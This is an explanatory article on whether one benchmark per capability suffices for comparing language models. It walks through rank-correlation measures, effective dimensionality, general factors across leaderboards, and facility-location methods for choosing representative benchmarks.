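# Whether one benchmark per capability is enough, and how redundant benchmarks mislead model comparisons

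## What a benchmark score measures and how two rankings are compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside evaluators run it on many AI models to compare them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have scores on dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. A model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others, and running every benchmark on every model takes time and money. Evaluators therefore often group benchmarks by the ability they seem to test and run one from each group.

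An evaluator who has run a new model on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in English, may wonder whether to pay to run AGIEval too, another set of exam questions that has ranked past models in almost the same order. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared 52 language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found that five sets of exam questions, including MMLU and AGIEval, ranked them similarly. They concluded that "it suffices to evaluate just one representative". Whether that is good advice depends on how one measures the similarity of two rankings, and even more on what the evaluator wants the score for.

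A suite is a collection of benchmarks that its publishers report together, often as one average. The distinction between a benchmark and a suite is loose. MMLU consists of tests in 57 subjects, and *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) treats each subject as a separate benchmark, while Zan and colleagues cluster MMLU as a single benchmark. An examination suite counts as one benchmark when only its average is compared.

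A score matrix is a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Many cells are empty because nobody ran that model on that benchmark. Smola pooled nine leaderboards into a matrix of 118 models and 114 benchmarks, and only 31 percent of its cells hold a score.

A capability cluster is a group of benchmarks that evaluators treat as measuring the same ability. They can group benchmarks by subject or by similarity of scores, and the two methods can give different clusters. Zan and colleagues classed three benchmarks as summarisation, but the three fell into different clusters when grouped by score. The representative benchmark is the one evaluators run in place of the whole cluster. Its target is what it stands in for, which may be a benchmark they don't run, such as AGIEval, or the capability itself, such as knowledge of academic subjects. Anyone can check how well MMLU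 predicts AGIEval because the score matrix has a column for AGIEval, but it has none for knowledge of academic subjects, so that prediction can't be checked in the same way.

### What the questions look like

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25 percent on average. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a short question that asks whether bromine at standard temperature and pressure is a colourless gas, a red-brown volatile liquid, a colourless volatile liquid or a yellow metallic solid. The model gets the point if it chooses the red-brown volatile liquid. Other questions take more work, such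 as one where the model must infer from blood results after thyroid surgery which vessel the surgeon damaged.

By 2024 the strongest models had similar scores near the top of MMLU's range, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They removed 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, added science and engineering problems from other sources, and increased the number of answer options to as many as ten. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 fields.

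C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart with 13,948 four-option questions in 52 subjects, at levels from middle school to professional qualifications. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues) includes an example chemistry question that gives the acidity of two solutions and of their mixture, from which the model must work out the ratio of the volumes. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) takes its 8,062 questions from exams that large numbers of people sit, including the American SAT, the law school admission test, the Chinese college entrance exam and the Chinese civil service exam. It excludes questions that need a human marker and keeps only multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions.

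The score on any of these benchmarks is the percentage of right answers under one particular way of asking. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 53.5 percent on MMLU-Pro when it had to answer at once and 72.6 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. On MMLU, the same change raised its score by only 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues also tried 24 reasonable wordings of the prompt, which generally moved scores by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and by about 2 on MMLU-Pro. A score therefore describes a model together with a prompt and an answering procedure, and two columns of a score matrix are comparable only if the procedure stayed the same within each column.

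### Three measures of agreement

Wang and colleagues ran five models on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro without letting them reason in writing. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 53.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 48.4 | 38.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 47.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 27.0 | 39.0 |

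Pearson's correlation, $r$, works on the scores themselves. For each model, take how far its MMLU score lies from the MMLU average (76.9) and how far its MMLU-Pro score lies from the MMLU-Pro average (41.6), and multiply the two. The five products add up to 458.9. Then divide by the largest sum that columns with this much spread could produce, which is 479.9:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}} = \frac{458.9}{479.9} = 0.956$$

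An $r$ of 1 would mean that the five models lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on the models' ranks, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, instead of their scores. When no models tie, it simplifies to $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Every difference here is zero, so $\rho = 1$.

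Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and in all ten the model that leads on MMLU also leads on MMLU-Pro, so tau is $(10-0)/10 = 1$. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) uses tau to give the share of misordered pairs, which is $(1-\tau)/2$.

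Suppose GPT-4-Turbo and Phi-3-medium had traded scores on MMLU-Pro. This could easily have happened, because they are 0.9 points apart and rewording the prompt can shift a score by more than that. Pearson's $r$ would fall from 0.956 to 0.940. Rho would fall to 0.9 and tau to 0.8, because the two benchmarks would order one of the ten pairs of models differently. With twenty models there would be 190 pairs, and the same swap would lower tau by about 0.01.

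Rho is more sensitive than tau to how far a model moves in the ranking. If GPT-4o had come last on MMLU-Pro and the other four had kept their order, four pairs would disagree, giving a tau of 0.2 and a rho of 0. If instead the top three models reversed their order and the bottom two swapped, four pairs would still disagree and tau would still be 0.2, but rho would be 0.5 because no model moves more than two places. *Signal and Noise* (2025) offers rho as an alternative to tau because rho takes account of how far apart the ranks are.

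A correlation of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) computed both Pearson's $r$ and Kendall's tau for many pairs of benchmarks and found that $r$ was generally about 0.2 higher. Some researchers had nevertheless applied the same cut-off of 0.8 to both score and rank correlations.

There is a good case for comparing benchmarks by rank. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses Spearman's rho because benchmarks saturate. Near the ceiling, real differences between models barely show in their scores, and the relation between two benchmarks' scores stops being linear. For example, at the top of the table, GPT-4o leads GPT-4-Turbo by half a point on MMLU but by five on MMLU-Pro. However, ranks discard margins. Llama-3-8B's lead of 0.6 points over Gemma-7B on MMLU counts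 for as much in tau as GPT-4o's lead of 21, though the smaller lead could be noise. *BenchBrowser* (2026) includes a sensible control for this. It draws two random samples of questions from the same benchmark, ranks the models on each, and computes tau between the two rankings. That tau is a rough upper limit on how well a different benchmark can be expected to agree with the original.

None of the three measures reflects the last column of the table. The two benchmarks order the models identically, but every model scores at least 30 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Pearson's $r$ doesn't capture such a drop. Subtracting exactly 30 points from every MMLU score gives a new column that correlates with the old one at exactly 1, because each model's distance from the average is unchanged. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change $r$ either. *MedGUIDE* (2025) gives the example of two benchmarks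 where every 10-point gain on one goes with an 8-point gain on the other, which is also a perfect linear relation.

### Many benchmarks at once

A correlation compares only two benchmarks at a time, so researchers use principal components to describe a whole score matrix. In a plot of the models in the table, with MMLU scores on the horizontal axis and MMLU-Pro scores on the vertical, the dots lie in a narrow band from Gemma-7B at the lower left to GPT-4o at the upper right. With a few hundred more models, the band might fill out into a cigar shape. The first principal component is the cigar's long axis, the direction in which the models differ most. The second is at right angles to it and captures the width. If both benchmarks are first rescaled to have equal spread, the long axis accounts for a share $(1+r)/2$ of the total variance, which is 98 percent for these five models.

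Each additional benchmark adds a dimension. A computer can find the cloud's long axes in the same way, even when there are too many dimensions to draw. Smola did this for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and two axes accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

When a single dimension explains most of the variation across benchmarks, researchers call it a general factor, and a model's position along it is the model's general level. Epoch AI built an index of model capability on the assumption that one such factor exists. A residual is the part of a model's score that its general level, or its score on a representative benchmark, doesn't predict. For example, the best-fitting straight line from MMLU to MMLU-Pro in the table gives Phi-3-medium a predicted MMLU-Pro score of 42.8 percent. It scored 47.5 percent, so its residual is +4.7 points.

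A general factor shows only that these models' scores on these benchmarks differ mostly along one dimension, not that the models have a general intelligence. Epoch AI points out that capability follows training compute and release date, so models from very different years will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark.

### Ordering models, estimating a level, finding failures

If the evaluator with the MMLU score wants to order models, for instance to choose the best of several candidates, rank correlation is the right quantity, and tau converts directly into the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order differently. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.99 between two mathematics benchmarks, OlympiadBench and OmniMath, which means that they disagree on the order of one pair in 200. For AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, tau with the other mathematics benchmarks was about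 0.62 to 0.71, or disagreement on roughly one pair in five to one in seven. That much disagreement could be acceptable for weeding out weak candidates, but not for announcing a winner.

Estimating a model's level is more demanding than ranking models. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance on MMLU at about 89.8 percent, partly by educated guess, and Zhong and colleagues compare models with the average and the top human test-takers. Judging whether a model has passed such a mark requires its score, or a prediction of that score with a known margin of error, and even a perfect rank correlation provides neither. The two rankings in the table are identical, yet the straight line fitted to the scores misses GPT-4-Turbo by 3.7 points and Phi-3-medium by 4.7. The error for a new model is likely to be larger, because these two models were used to fit the line.

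A correlation between average scores is nearly useless for finding specific failures, since two models can both score 80 percent and miss entirely different questions. GPT-3, the largest model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020, averaged 43.9 percent on MMLU. It scored 69 percent on US foreign policy but 26 percent on college chemistry, which is about what guessing yields. Even subject scores are sometimes too coarse to show why a model fails. Wang and colleagues had experts review 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, and the experts traced 39 percent to faulty reasoning, 35 percent to missing knowledge and 12 percent to miscalculation. This analysis required running the benchmark and keeping the model's answers.

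A model may also fail at something the representative benchmark doesn't test at all. Huang and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B on C-Eval, a set of questions in Chinese, when the model had the highest MMLU accuracy of any with freely downloadable weights. It answered 34.7 percent of the questions correctly, while ChatGLM-6B, a model less than a tenth of its size that had been trained on both Chinese and English, answered 38.9 percent correctly. Measuring a gap like that requires questions in Chinese.

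## How much current benchmarks overlap

Most pairs of well-known benchmarks rank models similarly, even when they cover different subjects. Epoch AI computed Spearman's rho for every pair in a set of 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

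Epoch AI's newsletter reports median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, based on 15 benchmarks. These figures fit the study's main claim that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them. However, Epoch AI's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and one paragraph swaps the two medians.

The individual correlations are less reliable than the median. Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, and two random orderings of five models reach a rho of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. A wide range of model release dates also inflates some correlations. METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily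 differ from those of other benchmarks.

Epoch AI takes the overlap as support for its single index of capability. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index combines 39 benchmarks and that a model's position on it predicts the model's individual scores very well. Among the 15 benchmarks, the median correlation with the index was 0.90. That result is partly circular because all 15 feed into the index. Even with that overlap, the lowest correlation was only 0.46.

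### Effective dimensionality

Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, which is a lot of correlations to take in. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, condense a whole score matrix into one number, its effective dimensionality (ED). The formula comes from physics and uses eigenvalues, which are the amounts of variance along each axis of the cloud of models:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

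Suppose three benchmarks are each rescaled to a variance of 1, two of them give identical scores, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The identical pair shares one axis with a variance of 2, and the third benchmark has its own axis with a variance of 1. No variance remains for a third axis, so the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, and ED is $3^2/(4+1) = 1.8$. This is less than 2 because the two axes carry unequal amounts of variance. ED would be 1 if all three benchmarks were identical, with eigenvalues of 3, 0 and 0, and 3 if all three were uncorrelated.

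For rescaled benchmarks there is a shortcut that avoids eigenvalues altogether. The denominator equals the sum of all the squared entries in the correlation table, including the 1s on the diagonal. In the example, five of the nine entries are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives 9/5 again. If every pair among $k$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r^2}$$

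Six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.73 have an ED of 1.6, fifteen have 1.8, and a thousand would still have less than 1.9. An ED under 2 is therefore roughly what to expect from correlations around 0.7, and it doesn't mean a suite contains fewer than two different tests. At $r = 0.73$, one benchmark predicts only 53 percent of the variance in another ($r^2$).

### Six benchmarks on 4,576 models

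The Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face, averages six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories) and IFEval (whether a model follows explicit instructions). Across 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found an ED of 1.7, with 76 percent of the variance along the first axis. Jason Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, got 1.78 for the same number of models on the same leaderboard. The small difference is probably because Wang rescales the benchmarks to equal spread and Sha and Zhao don't. By the shortcut above, 1.78 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.69 between pairs of benchmarks, close to Epoch AI's median.

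Sha and Zhao divide 1.7 by 6 and conclude that only 28 percent of the reported scores carry independent information. Dropping four benchmarks on that basis would be a mistake, because with a typical correlation of 0.69, one benchmark leaves about half the variance of another unexplained.

The case for dropping a benchmark is much stronger for BBH and MMLU-Pro, which have a rho of 0.96. In seven subgroups of models that Sha and Zhao checked, the pair's rho ranged from 0.88 (models with at least 30 billion parameters) to 0.97 (the Qwen family). At the other extreme, IFEval and MuSR have a rho of 0.32. All 15 pairs correlate positively over the full set of models, though some correlate negatively in a selection of 188 of them.

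Sha and Zhao also removed one benchmark at a time. Removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, more than any other benchmark. They call IFEval the only irreplaceable benchmark in the suite. The correlations support the general point, but the change in ED is a somewhat unreliable measure of redundancy. In the three-benchmark example, removing one of the duplicates raises ED from 1.8 to 2, and removing the third benchmark lowers it to 1. Removing a benchmark that falls between those two cases could leave ED unchanged even if it duplicates no other benchmark. The rho of 0.96 is better evidence that MMLU-Pro adds little to BBH.

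Benchmarks overlap less in a more varied suite. Jason Wang used Epoch AI's data on coding, mathematics, knowledge, agents, writing and other areas to compute an ED of 7.12 for 31 benchmarks on 49 leading models, which corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.33. Part of the drop in correlation is probably due to the models' similar strength, which tends to lower correlations. Still, the ED of 1.7 comes from six text benchmarks on thousands of open models, many of them small, so it doesn't describe the dimensionality of AI evaluation in general.

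### The general factor in other collections

Other researchers have measured the same overlap as the share of variance that one factor explains. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in 10 standard benchmarks across 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a share of almost 70 percent, and up to three factors larger than random data would produce. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent, but with only five benchmarks and 19 models.

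In the earliest of these analyses, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors rather than one. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, which together explained 82 percent of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, and the factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning. A year later, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found a dominant general factor that, by Krakauer's account, explained about 66 percent of the variance.

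The number of factors a study finds depends on which tests it includes. Three of the four tasks that loaded most heavily on Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor scored models directly on next-word prediction, which leaderboards of question-answering benchmarks leave out. More recently, Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle about completing patterns of shapes. The scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a general factor in one collection of benchmarks need not extend to every new test.

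Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a large first factor is largely a proxy for model size. Such a factor therefore does not reveal what the models have in common.

### Categories inside a benchmark

The labels designers give to parts of a benchmark are a poor guide to how differently those parts rank models. Sha and Zhao found an average rho of 0.95 between MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, and 0.99 between mathematics and physics, so any one subject would order these models almost the same way as another. ED at the subject level is 1.1, which is what the shortcut formula gives for 14 benchmarks correlated at 0.95.

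Sha and Zhao infer from this that MMLU-Pro measures one ability, which they identify as retrieving general knowledge, but the data don't show that. Models that are better at retrieval may also be better at calculation, and then economics and physics questions would rank them alike even if the two subjects required quite different skills. Sha and Zhao acknowledge in their limitations section that highly correlated items may test distinct capabilities that current models happen to have together.

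The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can use external software functions correctly, and it has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao correlated the categories across 109 models and merged the most similar ones step by step, which left seven groups. The largest has six categories in which the model must choose and combine several functions, and the next has five that involve a longer dialogue. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript form another group, with correlations of up to 0.84, and two web-search categories correlate at 0.91. Three categories remain on their own. One tests sensitivity to format, and the other two test whether the model recognises that none of the available functions is relevant. (These add up to 19, so one category is missing from the published list.)

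At the level of individual questions, BFCL's ED is only 1.5, because a single axis accounts for 81 percent of the variance. This is compatible with finding seven groups, since clustering counts a group however little variance it contributes, while ED gives small contributions very little weight. The number of groups also depends on the similarity threshold for merging categories.

BigCodeBench looks like the opposite case. It has 1,140 programming tasks under one label, practical coding, and its ED across 153 models is 29. Sha and Zhao tested whether this breadth came from the variety of software libraries the tasks use. A sample of 100 tasks from a single library, pandas, had an ED of about 18, and 100 tasks spread over seven libraries had an ED of about 19. The 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures had an ED of about 10. Topic, at least as defined by library, made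 almost no difference to ED.

They attribute the breadth to differences in the logical structure of the tasks. But their evidence is mostly that library overlap, difficulty and solution length explain only 10.6 percent of the variation in how strongly tasks correlate. The other 89 percent could include both differences in logic and a good deal of chance.

The gap between BigCodeBench and MMLU-Pro is also smaller than 29 against 1.1, because the 29 is based on single tasks and the 1.1 on averages over hundreds of questions. Measured on single questions, MMLU-Pro has an ED of 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with 118. BigCodeBench is still broader than some other benchmarks when the number of tasks and models is the same. When Sha and Zhao cut several benchmarks down to 300 tasks and 50 models, BigCodeBench had an ED of 19.7, compared with 7.5 for SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real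 software projects) and 1.5 for BFCL.

### Why the raw number is too high

Each task gives a model only a pass or a fail, and which of two equally good programs passes is partly luck. This weakens the correlation between tasks even when they all measure the same ability. If 1,140 tasks measured one ability, but so noisily that any two correlated at 0.18, the shortcut formula would give an ED of about 30, practically the same as BigCodeBench's. A high ED from pass-or-fail data may therefore indicate many abilities, or one ability and a lot of noise.

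Sha and Zhao acknowledge this bias. They simulated pass-or-fail results for models with between 1 and 20 underlying abilities. ED ranked the simulated benchmarks by breadth almost correctly, but it overestimated the number of abilities by a factor of 1.5 to 8, and by the most when there were few abilities. One remedy is to replace the ordinary correlation with the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two continuous abilities would have to correlate to produce the observed passes and failures. This lowers BigCodeBench's ED from 29 to about 16.

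In a stricter test, a permutation test, Sha and Zhao shuffled each task's results among the models 100 times. Shuffling keeps each task's pass rate but destroys any real relation between tasks, so any axes in the shuffled data are due to chance. In the real data, eight of BigCodeBench's axes were larger than 95 percent of their shuffled counterparts. The first was 12 times as large as chance would produce, but the eighth was only 1.03 times as large.

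Even an axis that beats chance may depend on which models are in the sample. For the split-half check, Sha and Zhao randomly divided the models into two halves, found the axes separately in each half and compared them, repeating this 50 times. The average correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first axis, 0.69 for the second and below 0.5 for all later ones. Sha and Zhao conclude that two or three dimensions are reliably reproducible, but these figures support one, and perhaps a second. The first axis is general programming ability, and the second separates models specialised for code from general-purpose ones.

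Parallel analysis, another comparison with random data, gives similar results. The table shows it for four benchmarks at the level of single tasks.

| Benchmark | Models | Share of variance on first axis | Raw ED | Axes larger than in random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 109 | 81% | 1.5 | 3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 52 | 37% | 6.2 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 134 | 34% | 7.9 | 4 |
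| BigCodeBench | 153 | 17% | 28.9 | 9 |

The range shrinks from about twentyfold to threefold. BFCL also shows that ED isn't an upper limit on the number of dimensions, although Sha and Zhao describe it as one. Its second and third axes are larger than those in random data, but so much smaller than the first that they barely raise ED. An evaluator who looked only at ED would miss the smaller abilities, such as recognising when no function applies.

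### Agreement as quality and agreement as waste

Sha and Zhao treat high agreement between benchmarks as a reason to run fewer of them. They suggest that a new benchmark should have a rho below 0.7 with every benchmark already in a suite, and that one of any two benchmarks with a rho above 0.9 can be dropped. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, do almost the opposite, giving a benchmark a higher quality score the more closely its ranking of models matches those of other benchmarks in its field.

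Qian and colleagues ran 11 models from four families on five benchmarks each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. Their published values of Kendall's tau, averaged over the ten pairs of benchmarks in each field, are 0.74 for mathematics, 0.70 for reasoning and 0.63 for knowledge. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so two typical benchmarks rank about seven pairs of models in opposite order in mathematics, eight in reasoning and ten in knowledge. The lowest value is 0.43, between MMLU-Pro and IFBench, but IFBench tests instruction following, so its place in the knowledge group is debatable.

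The figures for knowledge are probably too low. Qian and colleagues also print the models' scores, which put only one of the 55 pairs of models in a different order on SuperGPQA (another set of graduate-level questions) than on MMLU-Pro. That makes tau 0.96, but their correlation table lists 0.69. Across all ten pairs of knowledge benchmarks, the average tau calculated from the printed scores is 0.81. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few models. The 95 percent interval for MMLU-Pro's average agreement with the other four benchmarks runs from 0.21 to 0.85.

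In the same scores, BBH and MMLU-Pro have a rho of 0.91 across the 11 models. Qian and colleagues never compared the two because they put them in different fields. The result fits Sha and Zhao's finding that the two are close to interchangeable, and it is another case where an evaluator choosing benchmarks by subject label would have run both.

The two attitudes to agreement are compatible because one concerns a benchmark's quality and the other concerns how much it adds to existing benchmarks. If a new mathematics benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as four established ones, that is some evidence that its answer key is sound and its scores aren't mostly noise. It is also evidence that someone who has already run the other four will learn little from the fifth. OlympiadBench and OmniMath, for example, have a tau of 0.99. Qian and colleagues rate both among the best mathematics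 benchmarks in their set, and by Sha and Zhao's rule one of them could be dropped. Both judgements seem right. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) similarly says that, among benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world, a highly redundant one may be valuable as a representative of the others.

Each approach can misjudge a benchmark, however. Counting agreement as quality penalizes a benchmark that measures something new, and Qian and colleagues concede that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular. They limit the problem by giving agreement only 30 percent of the quality score. The rest depends on how widely a benchmark spreads the models' scores and on whether larger models in a family also answer correctly the questions that smaller ones get right. The other approach, which counts disagreement as information, would rate a broken benchmark highly.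 A benchmark that assigned scores at random would correlate with nothing, so it would easily pass the 0.7 test and raise the suite's ED.

The control from *BenchBrowser*, which compares a benchmark with itself, can help explain why a benchmark disagrees with others. If it agrees with itself, it is measuring something the others miss, but if it doesn't, the disagreement may be only noise. AIME 2024 would be a good candidate for this check because it agrees least with the other mathematics benchmarks and has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and among the 11 models, three tie at 16.7 percent and two at zero.

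## How a representative benchmark is chosen and how well it predicts the rest

Evaluators already leave out tests to save money. *HELM Lite* (2023), a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes only five of MMLU's 57 subjects: abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. It also includes only five of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of tests of legal interpretation, and gives efficiency as the reason for both cuts. (The framework behind the leaderboard, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, has been in maintenance mode since June 2026.) Efficiency doesn't explain why Stanford chose these five MMLU subjects in particular. Scores from earlier models can guide that choice and show how much the other 52 subjects would have added.

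### From correlations to a choice

A simple way to choose representatives is to correlate every pair of columns in the score matrix, group the columns that correlate strongly, and pick from each group the benchmark with the highest average correlation with the other members. Smola describes a small suite that is useful for seeing how this works. It has three chemistry tests that are near-duplicates, two tests that correlate only weakly with chemistry (call them law and coding), a slightly noisy average of law and coding, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Smola gives no numbers, so assume these correlations:

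- 0.95 between any two chemistry tests
- 0.75 between the average and law, and between the average and coding
- 0.25 between the average and each chemistry test
- 0.20 between law and coding, and between either of them and chemistry
- 0 between the outlier and everything else

Grouping the benchmarks gives three clusters. One contains the three chemistry tests, another contains law, coding and their average, and the third contains only the outlier. The three chemistry tests represent their cluster equally well. In the second cluster, the average is the best representative because it correlates at 0.75 with both law and coding, while law's mean correlation with the other two members is only 0.475. An evaluator with the budget for three benchmarks can use one from each cluster, but the grouping doesn't show which cluster to drop if the budget covers only two.

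Facility location handles the grouping and the choice in one step. The name comes from a planning problem in which a company must decide where to put a few warehouses so that none of its customers is far away. Benchmarks take the place of the customers, and the ones the evaluator runs take the place of the warehouses. Smola adopted the objective from Yao and colleagues, who had used it to select benchmarks earlier in 2026:

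$$F(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i \in A} r^{+}_{ij}$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected benchmarks, $N$ is the number of benchmarks in the suite, and $r^{+}_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$, with negative values set to zero. Each benchmark contributes its correlation with the selected benchmark it correlates with most, so a selected benchmark contributes 1, its correlation with itself.

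Trying every possible set takes too long for a large suite, so Smola adds one benchmark at a time, always the one that raises the total most. Starting with a chemistry test gives a total of 3.55: 1 for the test itself, 0.95 for each of the other two chemistry tests, 0.20 each for law and coding, and 0.25 for the average. Starting with the average would give 3.25 and starting with the outlier only 1, so a chemistry test comes first. The table shows the results of different second picks.

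| Selected | Chemistry tests | Law and coding | Average | Outlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry + average | 1, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 5.40 |
| Chemistry + law | 1, 0.95, 0.95 | 1, 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.85 |
| Chemistry + outlier | 1, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 4.55 |
| Two chemistry tests | 1, 1, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.60 |

The average is the best second pick because it also represents law and coding. Greedy selection like this always reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible total. In Smola's four main matrices, it averaged at least 98.8 percent for sets of three.

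The sum counts every benchmark equally, so including many versions of one test makes that test more likely to be picked first. A chemistry test is picked first here only because the suite has three of them.

### Why the most different benchmark is a poor choice

Picking the second benchmark because it differs most from the first, and so adds the most new information, can fail to improve predictions of the remaining benchmarks. Engineers who place sensors use a formal version of this rule, which maximises entropy, a measure of how uncertain the readings are jointly. Applied to benchmarks, the rule adds the one that the selected benchmarks predict worst. In the example, that is the outlier, whose scores give no information about law, coding or their average.

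Smola's second objective, explained variance, shows the loss. Facility location counts only each benchmark's best single representative. Explained variance uses all the selected benchmarks together in a linear regression and adds up the share of each benchmark's variance that the regression explains. Smola judges predictions by $R^2$, which is this share averaged over the unselected benchmarks. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than giving every new model the average score of past models, and a negative value means worse than that. With the correlations above, selecting a chemistry test and the average gives an $R^2$ of 0.59 for the other five benchmarks, while selecting a chemistry test and the outlier gives 0.39.

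The outlier may still belong in the suite if someone cares about what it tests. Facility location would choose it third, because by then no other pick adds more than 0.25. Sha and Zhao's rule is that a new benchmark should have a rho below 0.7 with everything already in a suite. This is sensible for widening the suite, but it would fail for choosing representatives, because a benchmark that correlates with nothing can't represent anything else.

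A benchmark can also look different because something is wrong with its scores. Smola simulated contamination, where test questions leak into the training data of some models, by choosing 30 percent of models at random and raising their scores on one benchmark by a fifth of the score range. Facility location and explained variance never selected that benchmark among the first five. The entropy rule selected it among the first five in 90 percent of the simulations on a suite of text-embedding tasks, because inflated scores are harder to predict from the other benchmarks.

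A related rule, mutual information, measures how much information the selected scores give about the unselected ones. Its first pick is the benchmark that the others predict best, which need not be a good predictor itself. On a mixed matrix of 114 benchmarks, it usually began with the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. The other benchmarks together predicted that score with an estimated $R^2$ of 0.95, but on its own it predicted them with an $R^2$ of only 0.17. Smola had recommended mutual information in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the recommendation. Its apparent advantage over entropy came from the first step, where all benchmarks tie on entropy and rounding errors had determined the choice.

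### How far one benchmark goes

Smola tested the selections by setting aside a tenth of the models, using the rest to estimate the correlations and choose the benchmarks, and then predicting the set-aside models' scores on the other benchmarks. The table gives the average $R^2$ over 50 such splits.

| Score matrix | Models | Benchmarks | One, by facility location | Five, by facility location | Five at random |
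|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 0.860 | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (text-embedding tasks) | 263 | 56 | 0.659 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 | 114 | 0.317 | 0.614 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, early version | 83 | 49 | −0.033 | 0.053 | 0.120 |

An $R^2$ is easier to judge when converted to an error in points. Suppose the scores on some benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points across models. An $R^2$ of 0.860 then corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.6 points, and an $R^2$ of 0.919 to an error of 4.3 points. On the pooled leaderboards, predicting from one benchmark would give an error of about 12 points, and predicting from five would give an error of about 9.

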